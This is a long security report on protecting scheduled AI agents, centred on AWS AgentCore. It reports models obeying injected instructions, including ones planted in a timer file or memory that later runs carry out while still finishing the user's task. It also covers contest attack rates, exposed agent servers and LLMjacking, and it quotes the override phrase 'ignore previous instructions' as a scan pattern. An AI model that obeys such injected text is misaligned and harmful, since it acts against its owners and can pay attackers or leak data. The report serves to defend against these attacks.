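Dantuluri and Sundi compared the broker with a simple agent system they had written, in which agents shared one broad credential and the model decided what to allow. They tried misusing an agent's authority, replaying a stolen token, gaining extra permissions and taking over a sub-agent. All four attacks worked against the simple system, but the broker blocked them. The broker also resisted 11 attacks on its own design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions through the broker, compared with all 8,100 when it held the broad credential. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds.

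These results show that the mechanism can work and that checking every call adds almost no delay. They are weaker evidence of how well a company would use it. The broker was about 160 lines of Python in a synthetic environment, and both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. The figure was 1.5 actions mostly because the permission lists were short. A company would have to write those lists itself, and an attacker could still misuse any action on them. For example, if the invoice agent may pay a supplier, the broker would presumably allow a payment of the wrong amount unless the token also limited the amount.

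In one test, the stolen-token protection also failed to stop an attacker who could present the victim agent's identity from using its token. An intruder who controls the news agent through a prompt is already working from inside the agent's machine, so tying the token to that machine wouldn't help, and only the short list of permitted actions would.

The broker's tokens expire quickly, but a weekly job may run for months, so the original grant has to stay valid that long or someone has to renew it. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey that runs no tests of its own, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that a delayed operation can outlast the approval behind it. A queued message might go out after someone has withdrawn permission to send it, so checking permission only when the job starts isn't always enough.

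Two designs in the survey are relevant to scheduled jobs. In VERA, a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of authorisation remains, so a payroll job authorised by two managers could keep running after one of them leaves. In SUDP, a separate custodian keeps the credentials and carries out only operations that match what the user approved. A caller who took over the agent could not steal credentials from it, but the user would have to approve a scheduled job's operations in advance.

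Surapani and colleagues consider the main unsolved problems to be enforcement at run time and "aggregation bounds", which are limits on what many permitted actions can add up to. For example, if an agent runs hourly and a caller may read ten invoices per run, the caller could collect 240 in a day without breaking a rule on any run.

Revoking access also does not delete what the agent has already saved. Zhou and Zhang note that a stored result can remain available after someone loses access to its source. If the finance director's routine wrote payment summaries to a shared folder, those files would remain after the director left, and anyone who could prompt an agent with access to the folder could ask for them.

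## Limiting what the agent can do, whoever prompts it

Outsiders can still get text to an agent after its invocation API is closed, because the agent reads content they write. The news agent reads the titles of Reddit posts every hour, and anyone with a Reddit account can write one. An invoice agent reads attachments from suppliers, and a support agent reads tickets from customers.

The fourth view is that if an owner can't control all the text an agent reads, the agent's permissions have to be safe under any prompt. AWS gives similar advice on its security blog, telling owners to assume that an agent could use every permission it holds, including in ways they never intended. With this approach, the owner doesn't need to know what went wrong. Whether an attempt to delete a table results from an unwanted caller, an injected instruction or a mistake by the model, AWS refuses it if the agent's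 role doesn't allow it. Checking callers doesn't protect against a model that mistakes production data for temporary files, which is one of AWS's examples.

Limiting an agent's permissions can't remove the ones its job needs. An agent that pays invoices needs permission to make payments, so even with a narrow role it could pay the wrong account.

### What a fixed prompt stops and what it leaves

Enforcing a fixed task at the entrypoint stops every attack that depends on text supplied by the caller. It doesn't stop an instruction in a Reddit title, because the fixed task includes reading Reddit. It also doesn't remove instructions that an earlier run saved to a file.

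Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, measured that last case on Nanobot, an open-source personal assistant. By default, a timer starts Nanobot every 30 minutes with a fixed prompt to open HEARTBEAT.md and carry out the tasks listed there. The agent can edit this file. The attacker can only place text in something the agent will read, such as an email asking it to add a "weekly tracking" task to the list. They can't access the file or call the agent themselves.

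The benchmark has 101 attack tasks across 12 everyday scenarios, such as email and banking. In 35 tasks, the injected text is meant to cause immediate harm. In 30, it is meant to add a task to the timer's file, and the other 36 target a memory file that Nanobot loads into every new session. After each attempt to plant an instruction, Xu and colleagues started five fresh sessions and recorded whether the agent acted on it.

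| Model | Immediate attacks that worked (of 35) | Instructions planted in the timer's file (of 30) | Acted on in the first timed run | Acted on in the fifth timed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GLM-5 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21 | 18 | 17 | 15 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20 | 28 | 23 | 21 |

Getting an instruction into the file was the hard part for the attacker. Once it was there, most models carried it out nearly every time the timer fired, and they were still doing so five rounds later. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model in Hanchett's news agent, accepted only three of the 30 instructions but acted on all three in every round. The best models accepted so few instructions that their ranking is uncertain.

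These numbers probably overstate the danger to the news agent's files, because Nanobot's fixed prompt tells the model to execute whatever the file contains, while Hanchett's tells it to read snapshots as news. The memory results are closer to Hanchett's design, because AgentCore also loads stored conversations before the model reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved eight of the 36 memory instructions and acted on six to eight of them in each later session, when a user asked about a related subject.

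Xu and colleagues also tested text-only defences. A general warning in the system prompt stopped Claude Sonnet 4.6 from saving any of the instructions, but its score on legitimate work under attack fell from 87.9% to 78.6%. The same warning made Qwen3 more vulnerable to the memory attacks. Another defence labelled the stored files as untrusted, much as Anthropic labels text sent to a routine. The label reduced planting but rarely stopped an instruction already in the file.

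### How often injected instructions work

Success rates vary widely between tests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Contestants could see the agent's whole conversation, which someone attacking through a Reddit post could not, but they had to hide the attack from the user.

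Even at the lowest rate, 0.5%, an attacker who got one new attempt into each run of an hourly agent would succeed about once every eight days. This is a rough estimate, because real attempts aren't independent and an attack that fails once may keep failing.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found higher attack success rates on longer jobs. The researchers gave 19 models 40 command-line tasks and hid 56 kinds of attack in places such as file contents, file names and terminal output. Over 26,220 attacked runs without defences, the average success rate was 19.6%, and individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, but the researchers warn against taking this as evidence of robustness because a spending cap cut many of its runs short.

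GPT-5 followed the injected instruction in 26.3% of attacked runs and finished the user's task in 94.3%, so it did both in at least a fifth of them. The owner of a scheduled agent therefore can't assume that the agent did nothing else just because the digest arrived on time.

The software around the model also affects whether attacks work. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed 456 successful attacks in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, only 22.4% worked again. Neither benchmark tested AgentCore's harness, and newer models may resist better, so none of these percentages is an estimate for the news agent. But they do show that an owner can't count on the model to refuse. Even the best defence compared, explicit instructions to ignore injected text, only cut the success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% on a subset of tasks chosen because attacks often worked there.

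### AWS's privilege rule

AWS tells owners to give the execution role "equal or fewer privileges than the principals who can invoke it". A principal is any identity that AWS can authenticate, including a program's role. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* repeats the rule but uses "users" instead of "principals".

The news agent breaks the rule because its execution role can call a model, open browser sessions and read the agent's memory, while the trigger function's role can do none of these. Hanchett could satisfy the rule's wording by removing those permissions from the execution role, but then the agent couldn't collect news. Giving the trigger function the same permissions would also satisfy it, but then anyone who took over the function could use them directly. Almost every scheduled agent has this problem, because a timer only needs permission to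 start the job.

AWS makes no exception for timers, so what follows is an interpretation. AWS presents the rule as a way to prevent privilege escalation, and its purpose is presumably to stop anyone from using the agent to gain a power the owner would refuse them. On that reading, the owner should ask whether it would be acceptable for each party who can get text to the agent to use the role, rather than compare two lists of permissions.

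For the news agent, the answers are:

- **The owner** already has all of these permissions in the AWS account, so nothing changes.
- **The trigger function** would gain a browser, a model and the owner's stored conversations if an intruder controlled it. The owner could live with the browser and the model, and could switch off memory for scheduled runs.
- **The reporting script** has no reason to use any of them and should lose its invoke permission.
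- **The author of a Reddit post** has no AWS privileges at all, so the role should hold nothing that would do serious damage in a stranger's hands.

The Reddit author sets the strictest limit, and the news agent roughly meets it. An invoice agent can't meet that limit because it has to read financial records while handling documents that outsiders wrote. Its owner needs further checks on what the agent does with that access.

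### Setting limits before the timer fires

When a scheduled agent runs at 06:00, nobody is there to approve or refuse a risky step, as a person using an agent interactively could. *Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running agents inside other programs, includes a nightly digest among its examples. The program that starts the agent sets the number of steps, the available tools and the working folder in advance. It also requires the reply to end with one line in an exact format, giving the digest's location and the number of items, so that ordinary code can check whether the run produced what it should.

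AWS's harness has similar settings, but those set in the request's fields don't protect against a direct caller, who can choose their values. They do protect against text on a web page, which can't change the fields after the trigger function has sent the request.

| Limit | Can injected text change it? | Can a direct caller change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Execution role | No | No |
| Network settings | No | No |
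| List of permitted tools | No | Yes, for that call |
| Limits on steps, time and tokens | No | Yes, for that call |
| Stored files | Yes, in the current session | Yes, in any session whose ID it knows |

The owner can therefore rely on the execution role and the network settings to limit the agent, whoever prompts it. The other limits work against direct callers only if the owner also keeps the list of callers short.

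#### A role limited to named resources

AWS's sample role for a harness is a starting point that needs trimming. It lets the agent call every foundation model in every region and use the Code Interpreter, a tool for running programs that the news agent doesn't have. AWS tells owners to replace the wildcards with specific resources before production. For the news agent, the permission to call models could shrink to this:

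```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": [
    "bedrock:InvokeModel",
    "bedrock:InvokeModelWithResponseStream"
  ],
  "Resource": ["SONNET_PROFILE_ARN", "SONNET_MODEL_ARN"]
}
```

A caller could still request a more expensive Bedrock model through the harness, but the role would not have permission to call it. Hanchett let AWS's command-line tool create the role. The tool grants permissions based on the features the owner has configured, so the real role may already be narrower than the sample.

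AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends IAM Access Analyzer, which drafts a policy from the actions CloudTrail has recorded. This suits a scheduled agent, since one day of runs covers both of the news agent's jobs. The owner should still read the draft, because anything the agent did under an injected instruction that day would look like normal use. AWS also recommends a permission boundary, a separate policy that caps what a role can do even if someone later attaches a broader one.

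#### No shell unless the job needs one

An owner can remove the harness's default shell with allowedTools, the list of permitted tools. A shell is the most useful tool for an attacker, because it lets them run any command if the agent obeys a single instruction.

The agent uses the shell to fetch Reddit's feeds and create folders, so Hanchett would have to replace both uses before switching it off. The owner could create the folders once by hand, and a tool that only fetches web pages could fetch the feeds, if Reddit accepts its requests. The list would then contain the browser, the page fetcher and the file editor. AWS advises checking that such network tools can't reach addresses on the agent's own machine. The list doesn't affect AWS's separate API for running commands, so the owner has to restrict that through invoke permissions.

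#### Separate sessions and storage

Hanchett uses one session for the hourly runs and for questions, so that the agent can answer from its saved files. But anything pasted into the chat can also lead the agent to change a file that the next scheduled run reads. With the planned two-way Telegram chat, any message the bot accepts could do the same.

Using a different session ID for questions fixes this, because AWS ties session storage to the ID. The question session would then need another way to read the digests, such as a shared folder or storage bucket, and AWS requires a private network for either. The agent can edit files even if they are marked read-only, because AWS stores file permissions on persistent storage but doesn't enforce them inside a session. The restriction has to come from the execution role, and all sessions of one harness share that role, so the questions need the separate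 read-only agent proposed earlier.

Separating the sessions doesn't help when a scheduled run saves an injected instruction for the next one. Starting every run with an empty folder would prevent this, but the news agent couldn't make its hourly comparisons. A compromise is to save only the fields the comparison needs, such as the title, score and link, and have ordinary code discard the rest. A title can still contain an instruction, but it has less room for one than a whole page.

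#### Spending and run limits

AWS's *Observability and cost controls* lists default limits of 75 steps and one hour per call, with no limit on tokens. Hanchett keeps the 75 steps, cuts the time limit to 30 minutes and sets no token limit. An owner who adds a token limit should test it, because AWS describes maxTokens as a budget for the whole call in *Observability and cost controls* but as a limit per step in its API reference. A setting of 8,192 could therefore allow 8,192 tokens per call or, over 75 steps, up to 614,400.

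None of these settings limits how many calls a caller can make. An alarm on the number of calls can reveal an extra caller, since the timer makes exactly 24 calls a day and the owner makes only a few more. It should count InvokeAgentRuntime events, because CloudTrail records harness calls under that name and not as InvokeHarness. The alarm would not detect a prompt injection, which adds no calls.

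#### A tool list for unattended runs

The agent framework PraisonAI has a RunPolicy feature for scheduled runs. Before each run, it removes forbidden tools from the agent and scans the prompt for suspicious phrases. If the scan passes, the agent runs. RunPolicy can then save the full output to an audit folder, and it restores the agent's original tools at the end.

By default it removes two tools. One creates scheduled jobs, so an unattended agent can't schedule more work for itself. The other sends interactive messages, which make no sense when nobody is there to answer. Everything else stays, including any shell. An owner can add tools to the forbidden list, but assigning a new list replaces the defaults, so a careless edit that bans the shell would allow self-scheduling again. A list of permitted tools is safer for a job that never changes:

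```python
from praisonai.scheduler import RunPolicy

policy = RunPolicy(
    allowed_toolsets={"fetch_page", "save_snapshot"},
    audit_dir="/mnt/audit/news-agent",
)
```

The two tool names are examples. In the Nanobot test, the agent scheduled the attacker's task with its ordinary file-writing tool, so removing a scheduling tool would not have stopped it. Replacing the file-writing tool with a save_snapshot tool that could write only to the snapshot folder would have stopped it.

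The prompt scan adds little protection. It looks for six patterns, such as "ignore previous instructions", and an attacker can easily use other words. It also runs before the agent starts, so it doesn't check the web pages the agent opens later.

### Narrowing the role for a single run

An agent with several jobs needs an execution role broad enough for all of them. An invoice agent that reconciles accounts every night and pays suppliers on Fridays would hold the payment permission all week. AWS confirms that owners can't configure AgentCore to narrow the execution role for a single call.

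AWS's workaround is to give the execution role few permissions. That role can write logs and assume a second role that has access to the data. When the agent's code assumes the second role, it attaches a session policy, a set of limits that applies only to the temporary credentials it receives. Those credentials allow only what both the second role and the session policy permit.

```python
credentials = sts.assume_role(
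    RoleArn="INVOICE_DATA_ROLE_ARN",
    RoleSessionName="nightly-reconciliation",
    Policy=READ_INVOICES_ONLY,
    DurationSeconds=900,
)["Credentials"]
```

The reconciliation tools use these credentials, which don't allow payments and expire after 15 minutes. The owner's code has to choose the session policy from the task name, because if the model chose it, an injected instruction could lead the model to choose the broad version.

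This works only if the model can't bypass those tools. Any command that runs on the agent's machine can use the execution role, so an agent with a shell could assume the second role again without the session policy and get all of that role's permissions. An owner who needs the shell should use two agents with separate execution roles and have the trigger function call the right one. Using two agents is also the practical choice on the managed harness, where the owner doesn't write the code that would assume a role. The news agent could be split this way, because only the collection run needs a browser.

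### Checking each action, not just each tool

A list of tools determines whether an agent can make payments, but not whom it may pay. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) looked for a mandatory check between the model's request for a tool and the tool's execution in the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex (another framework for building agents) and the payments company Stripe's toolkit for agents. The check had to compare the actual values in the request with a policy and refuse the request if it was unclear whether the policy allowed it.

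None of them has such a check by default. They confirm that the tool exists or is on a permitted list, and some also check that the values have the right type. An attacker's account number is valid text, so it passes. Developers can add their own checks or require a person's approval, but approval is of little use for an agent that runs overnight.

Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap in LangChain with a simulated shop. A fixed request, standing in for the output of a hijacked model, asked to change the shop's payout account to the attacker's. LangChain ran the tool and the account changed. The same request then went through ScopeGate, a program that Mellafe Zuvic wrote to check each call in this order:

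1. The tool must be on the policy's list.
2. Restricted values, such as account numbers, must be on an approved list.
3. An amount of money must be a real number between zero and a ceiling.
4. Where the policy requires it, the call must have a unique key, so that a repeated request doesn't pay twice.
5. ScopeGate refuses anything that fails a check or causes an error.

ScopeGate refused the change because the attacker's account was not on the approved list. It also blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that could read the reason for each refusal and try again. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in a control test. An earlier prototype had let through an amount of "NaN" ("not a number") because NaN never counts as greater than the ceiling.

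The demonstration shows that LangChain will execute such a request, but not how often a model would make one. Mellafe Zuvic cites a separate test of 27 models, in which injected text led the cheaper models to attempt an unauthorised action 60% of the time on average, and the flagship models 19%. Some models in each group had rates much higher than the group's average. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't call the framework defaults security bugs, because the frameworks leave authorisation to the developer.

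ScopeGate's published rules depend only on the action, not on who requested it, so they suit a scheduled agent that may get its instructions from the timer, an unwanted caller or an invoice. If the approved accounts come from the company's ledger, none of the three can make the agent pay an account that isn't in the ledger. Similarly, AWS policies can restrict the values in each call an agent makes to a tool through the AWS gateway. The harness's own shell doesn't go through the gateway, so those policies wouldn't cover it.

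The agent must not be able to change the approved list. An invoice agent that could also register new suppliers might add the attacker's account and later pay it, and every check would pass. The ceiling applies to each payment separately, so the owner also needs a daily limit on total payments.

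## How often agents answer callers without credentials

A narrow role and a check on each payment matter most when strangers can prompt the agent, so their value depends partly on how often that happens. A platform's login check protects most owners if open endpoints are rare mistakes, but if software commonly ships without a login check, an owner can follow its instructions and still leave an agent open to the internet.

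Evidence from 2026 shows that several self-hosted programs ship with no login check, but in the one scan that gives figures for each product, over 90% of the public installations of agent-building platforms weren't open. The large cloud platforms require credentials by default, so the question mostly concerns self-hosted agents.

### PraisonAI's open server

The agent framework PraisonAI, whose RunPolicy removes tools from scheduled runs, also shipped a web server that let other programs start agents. The server's code had authentication switched off and no token set, so the function meant to check callers approved everyone. When an owner started the server directly, it also listened on all of the machine's network interfaces.

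Corgea's *PraisonAI ships and generates a legacy API server with authentication disabled* reproduces the maintainers' advisory on the flaw, CVE-2026-44338. Without a token, any caller who could reach the server could:

- see the name of the file that defines the agents, and a list of the agents
- start the workflow in that file, as often as they liked
- receive whatever the workflow returned

PraisonAI's server did not check who was calling, but callers could not choose the task. The server required a message, ignored its contents and ran the owner's workflow. The maintainers point out that this differs from letting strangers inject prompts, and that the harm depends on what the workflow is allowed to do.

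In *CVE-2026-44338*, Clark (2026), who directs threat research at the cloud security company Sysdig, thinks the easiest abuse is running up the owner's model bill. Clark adds that PraisonAI workflows often include tools that write files, run code or send messages, and that each extra run would use those tools again.

The flaw affected every version from 2.5.6 to 4.6.33, and the maintainers fixed it in 4.6.34. A newer PraisonAI command for serving agents was already safer, because it accepts connections only from the same machine by default and can require a key. Two owners running the same version could therefore have had very different exposure, depending on which command they used.

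Upgrading to 4.6.34 apparently did not secure the server that PraisonAI can also generate for an owner to deploy. The maintainers' advisory had mentioned that this server had the same default. *PYSEC-2026-465* (2026), an entry in OSV's database of flaws in open-source software, lists the generated server as open by default up to version 4.6.39 and fixed in 4.6.40.

According to OSV, the generated server passes the caller's input to the agent, which would let a stranger write the task. This is a more serious fault than the maintainers described. The test in the entry confirms that authentication was off, but it doesn't send a prompt, so the evidence for this part is weaker. OSV also warns that anyone who follows the quick-start instructions gets a server that others can reach over the network. The code it quotes accepts connections only from the same machine unless the owner changes the address,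 which PraisonAI's sample configuration does. Owners who copied the sample were exposed, but those who kept the code's defaults probably weren't.

#### The first probe

Sysdig runs sensors at several cloud providers to measure how soon attackers look for a newly published flaw. According to Clark, GitHub published the PraisonAI advisory at 13:56 UTC on 11 May 2026. At 17:32, a scanner began probing for common weaknesses unrelated to PraisonAI. At 17:40, 3 hours and 44 minutes after the advisory appeared, it sent a request without credentials for PraisonAI's list of agents. The scanner made about 70 requests in each of two 50-second bursts, so it was almost certainly automated.

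Sysdig did not see the scanner start the workflow. Clark thinks the scanner was checking which servers were vulnerable so that other tools could return to them later. The recorded requests only tested for the flaw, although Clark's article calls this exploitation. The requests reached Sysdig's own sensors, so they are not evidence that anyone attacked a real PraisonAI user.

The interval may also be longer than it looks. MITRE's *CVE-2026-44338*, the official record of the flaw, includes an assessment dated 8 May in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted that a working demonstration existed, so attackers may have had three days to prepare. Even so, an owner who installs updates once a week could easily have been too late.

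Clark says strangers' requests look the same as legitimate ones in the server's log, so an owner won't learn much from it about whether strangers used the server. Clark recommends looking at traffic at the edge of the network and checking the model provider's bills from 11 May onwards.

### What the internet scans counted

The security company Intruder ran one of the larger scans of 2026, which Marr describes in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*. The researchers searched public logs of website encryption certificates for addresses with names such as "ai" and "llm", and for the names of popular AI programs. They found just over two million hosts with about one million exposed services.

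The million is a poor denominator, because a service at an address containing "ai" may have nothing to do with agents. Marr's counts for individual products are more useful:

| Product | What it does | Found on the internet | Open without authentication | Share open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowise | Builds agents and chatbots from visual workflows | Over 2,650 | 92 | About 3.5% |
| Langflow | Builds agents and chatbots from visual workflows | Over 300 | 25 | About 8% |
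| Open WebUI | Gives people a chat page for their models | Over 12,000 | 24 | About 0.2% |
| Ollama | Runs models on the owner's machine | Over 5,200 | 1,652 | About 31% |

Marr also reports over 90 open agent platforms in sectors including government, marketing and finance. Most or all of these are probably the 92 Flowise instances, since Marr gives no separate count for n8n, the other agent platform in the article.

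Marr concludes that AI infrastructure is more exposed and misconfigured than any other software Intruder has investigated. Intruder sells a service that finds such exposures. The table supports Marr's conclusion for Ollama but not for Open WebUI, where about one installation in 500 was open. The Flowise and Langflow rows matter most for agents, and about one in 25 of their combined installations was open.

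One open Flowise installation displayed the workflows behind a whole chatbot business and a list of its stored credentials. Flowise hid the credentials' values, but a visitor could still have used the tools connected to them. Another open installation had tools for writing files and running code. Marr warns that an intruder could also have changed the workflows, which would have affected every later run.

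Intruder's 31% is higher than an earlier result from Cisco, which found more than 1,100 exposed Ollama servers, about 20% of which had models open to unauthorised use. Marr compares the two results and believes that the share of open Ollama servers is rising. But the difference could come from the samples, because Cisco used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, while Intruder chose addresses by name.

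#### Why "2% had an authentication gate" doesn't mean 98% were open

*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at the company Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, of which only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate.

An HTTP authentication gate makes the web server require credentials before it returns anything. Many programs check credentials later instead. They may show everyone a login page, or answer status requests without a key but require one for prompts. Such programs have no gate by this measure, but they still reject prompts from callers without credentials. The 2% therefore can't be converted into a share of agents that would accept such prompts, and it doesn't contradict Intruder's much lower rates for agent platforms.

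#### Login checks that let almost anyone in

Counting only servers without authentication can also understate the problem. LiteLLM, a library for connecting to many model providers, can run as a gateway to a company's paid accounts with those providers. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026) reports a scan by the security company Wiz, which found that 294 of 3,074 exposed gateways accepted the example administrator key. A simple scan would count these gateways as protected because they require a key. In Wiz's tests, the example key gave access to the owner's model-provider keys and could lead to the owner's cloud permissions.

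Open WebUI has a similar problem with registration. TechRadar's *Multiple OpenWebUI AI servers infected with cryptominers and infostealers* reports that researchers from the news site Cybernews found 98 servers with no authentication and more than 2,000 others that let anyone create an account. If Intruder counted only installations without a login, its 24 open installations would not include servers that let anyone register.

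#### What a scan can't see

Some of the open servers are honeypots, which are decoys that security companies run to imitate unprotected AI services and record what attackers do. A good honeypot looks like a real server to a scanner, and none of these counts shows how many honeypots it includes.

Researchers can't easily tell from a scan whether a server runs a bare model or an agent with tools. An Ollama server returns text. A stranger who prompts it can waste computing time but gets no access to an execution role or stored files unless the owner has connected them. For ethical reasons, Intruder sent each Ollama server only the word "Hello". Some replies mentioned cloud management or automated workflows, but a model's description of itself is weak evidence of what it can do. Open Flowise installations are an exception because they displayed their tools.

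Other scans count tools rather than agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect AI systems to tools and data. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* found 12,520 reachable MCP services at 8,758 addresses in April 2026, and explains that the protocol doesn't require authentication by default. It classed 687 of the services as offering control over a system, such as running commands. A stranger who could use one of these wouldn't need an agent, so closing the agent's endpoint wouldn't help.

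An outside scan can't detect whether an agent runs on a schedule, because the timer sends requests to the agent and the agent's replies to other callers need not reveal the schedule. An open news agent that runs on a schedule would look the same as an open chatbot that nobody had used for months.

### Clawdbot's control panels

Clawdbot is an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines and connect to messaging apps and other tools. It was renamed Moltbot and then OpenClaw in early 2026. An intruder who reaches its control panel can use the assistant to read files and run commands.

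Its default was safer than PraisonAI's. According to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, the program listens only to its own machine, and its documentation tells owners to use an encrypted tunnel for remote access. Many owners made it public anyway. Late in January 2026, several researchers tried to count them, and their results differ enormously:

- Constantinescu (2026), in *Moltbot security alert exposed Clawdbot control panels risk credential leaks*, reported hundreds of public control panels on 27 January.
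- Modat found 1,487 hosts that announced the program over the network, but could reach the control panel on only 88 of them on 28 January.
- The Decoder's *OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot) and Moltbook let attackers walk through the front door* cites a simple scan that found 954 instances with open gateway ports, many without authentication.
- Censys found 21,639 instances on 31 January by searching for web pages with the control panel's title.

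The Censys figure measures how many owners put the panel on the internet. It doesn't measure how many panels a stranger could use, because a page with the right title may still require a password.

HackingPassion reports that the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found over 1,800 panels, of which eight were completely open and 47 had working authentication. On those figures, both completely open panels and properly protected ones would be rare. HackingPassion describes the rest only as somewhere in between, which is too vague to yield a rate.

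Tenable blames owners who published the panel without a password, and also a flaw in Clawdbot, which treated any connection from its own machine as coming from the owner. Many people put Clawdbot behind a reverse proxy, a program that receives traffic from the internet and passes it on. When the proxy ran on the same machine, every visitor's request appeared to come from that machine, so Clawdbot treated every visitor as the owner.

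Clawdbot's rule was reasonable on a laptop, and a reverse proxy is a normal part of a web server, but combining them left the endpoint open. A scheduled agent could easily have the same fault. Its timer often runs on the same machine, so its owner may decide that local calls need no key. If someone later adds a proxy to reach the agent from a phone, that exemption would extend to everyone. To prevent this, either the proxy has to check callers or the agent has to require a key even for local calls.

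### What attackers want from an open model

Attackers often want the model more than anything connected to it. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an example that the security company Symantec recorded with a decoy posing as an unprotected AI service. The attackers sent the decoy the complete instructions for their own attack agent, expecting a working model to carry them out.

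Those instructions told the model to find new targets, break into them, steal databases and credentials, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. The agent could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person. The attackers also supplied about 74 tool definitions, so they did not depend on the victim's tools. The victim would have paid for the model and might have been the first suspect for anyone tracing the attacks. Symantec calls this kind of attack LLMjacking.

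The case also shows which agents are useful to such an attacker. An entrypoint that accepts only two task names would be useless, because the attacker couldn't give it instructions. PraisonAI's legacy server would have been nearly as useless, since it ignored messages. An open endpoint would be close to ideal if it let callers replace the instructions and the tools, as AWS's harness does for authorised callers.

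Symantec's decoy logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from people or programs looking for models, trying stolen keys or searching for configuration files. The full attack agent was therefore unusual, but an open endpoint would soon be noticed.

Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that decoys run by Pillar Security, another security company, recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. One group tested open endpoints and sold access to them at 40% to 60% below the normal price. A separate campaign looked for MCP servers and made up 60% of the attack traffic by the end of January. Pillar Security thinks the attackers in this second campaign wanted a way into companies' internal systems, which makes them a greater danger to an invoice agent than the resellers.

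The Cybernews study is better evidence than decoys of how often attackers harm real server owners, because decoys can only show what attackers try. The study covers only 98 servers, all running one product, Open WebUI, without authentication. Attackers had already compromised 45 of them and installed software that mined cryptocurrency and stole credentials. Only 11 were working normally with no sign of an intruder.

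### ServiceNow's weak identity check

An endpoint can require a credential and still let a stranger run agents as somebody else. ServiceNow's Virtual Agent API lets outside services, such as chat apps, pass employees' messages to its chatbot. In October 2025, Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found two faults in the connections ServiceNow had added for AI agents.

All customers' installations accepted the same secret, so anyone who learned it could contact every installation. A caller with the secret could supply an employee's email address, and ServiceNow treated the caller as that employee without requiring a password or a second login step. In a demonstration, Costello posed as an administrator and got one of ServiceNow's ready-made agents to create an account with full administrator rights.

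ServiceNow confirmed the impersonation in MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the official record of the flaw, which states that someone without a login could act as another user and do anything that user was allowed to do. The record lists the AI agents application as affected but doesn't describe anyone running an agent, so the evidence for that comes from Costello's work. AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later. ServiceNow also removed the ready-made agent. CISA's January 2026 assessment lists no known exploitation.

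Running the agent with the requester's rights would not have helped here, because ServiceNow had misidentified the requester. A scan for endpoints without authentication would probably have missed the flaw.

Costello also found that callers could run an active agent through this API even if nobody had made it available in a chat channel, which customers had generally assumed was impossible. Anyone who builds an agent to run only on a schedule might assume the same, and should check whether the platform gives every active agent an address that other callers can use.

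### How far this applies to scheduled agents

The scans mostly counted programs that owners host themselves, so they show very little about scheduled agents on AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. A scan might find the web address of Hanchett's planned Telegram chat, but it would not reveal the agent behind it.

The evidence applies better to self-hosted agents, because the server software is the same whether a person or a timer calls it. Self-hosted LangGraph servers, for example, have a built-in timer and don't require authentication by default. But the rates for scheduled agents may be higher or lower than the rates from the scans.

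These figures may be too high for scheduled agents, which often need no public address. If the timer runs on the same machine as the agent, the owner can block all incoming connections and the digest will still arrive. People who install Flowise or Open WebUI usually want to open it in a browser, often from another location, so they have more reason to put it on the internet.

These figures may be too low because a scheduled agent runs normally without a login check. The timer's request succeeds with or without a key, and no employee uses the agent each day who might notice that it never asks for a password. If the timer runs at another company, the agent also needs an address that the timer can reach over the internet, and an owner in a hurry may open that address to everyone.

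No published count separates scheduled agents from others, so nobody can say which effect is larger. An owner can check a single agent in a few minutes by calling it from an outside network without credentials. The agent should refuse requests to start a run and requests to list its agents or jobs. The owner should also try any example key from the documentation, and repeat the test after every upgrade and whenever someone adds a proxy.

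## Whether callers inside the organisation are a threat

Calling an agent from an outside network tests only whether strangers can prompt it. It wouldn't reveal the reporting script from the earlier trace, which runs inside the owner's AWS account and signs its requests with a valid role. Whether that script is a problem depends on how far the owner can trust callers that AWS has authenticated.

Callers inside the organisation can be a threat even if everyone in the company is honest, because an intruder who takes over a caller gets the same access. There is some reason to trust these callers, since they are the company's own people and programs and somebody gave each one its permissions. But researchers who examined AgentCore in 2025 and 2026 found that some of those permissions came from AWS's tools and ready-made policies, and went far beyond what the holder's work required.

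### Agents that could prompt every other agent

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the AgentCore starter toolkit, a command-line tool from AWS for deploying agents quickly. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’* gives the study's publication date as 8 April 2026. If a developer doesn't name an execution role, the toolkit creates one. Unit 42 found that the generated role let an agent do four things across the whole account:

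- prompt any other agent on AgentCore Runtime
- read and change any agent's stored conversations
- run code in any code interpreter, a separate service that executes code for agents
- download any container image, the package that holds an agent's program and files

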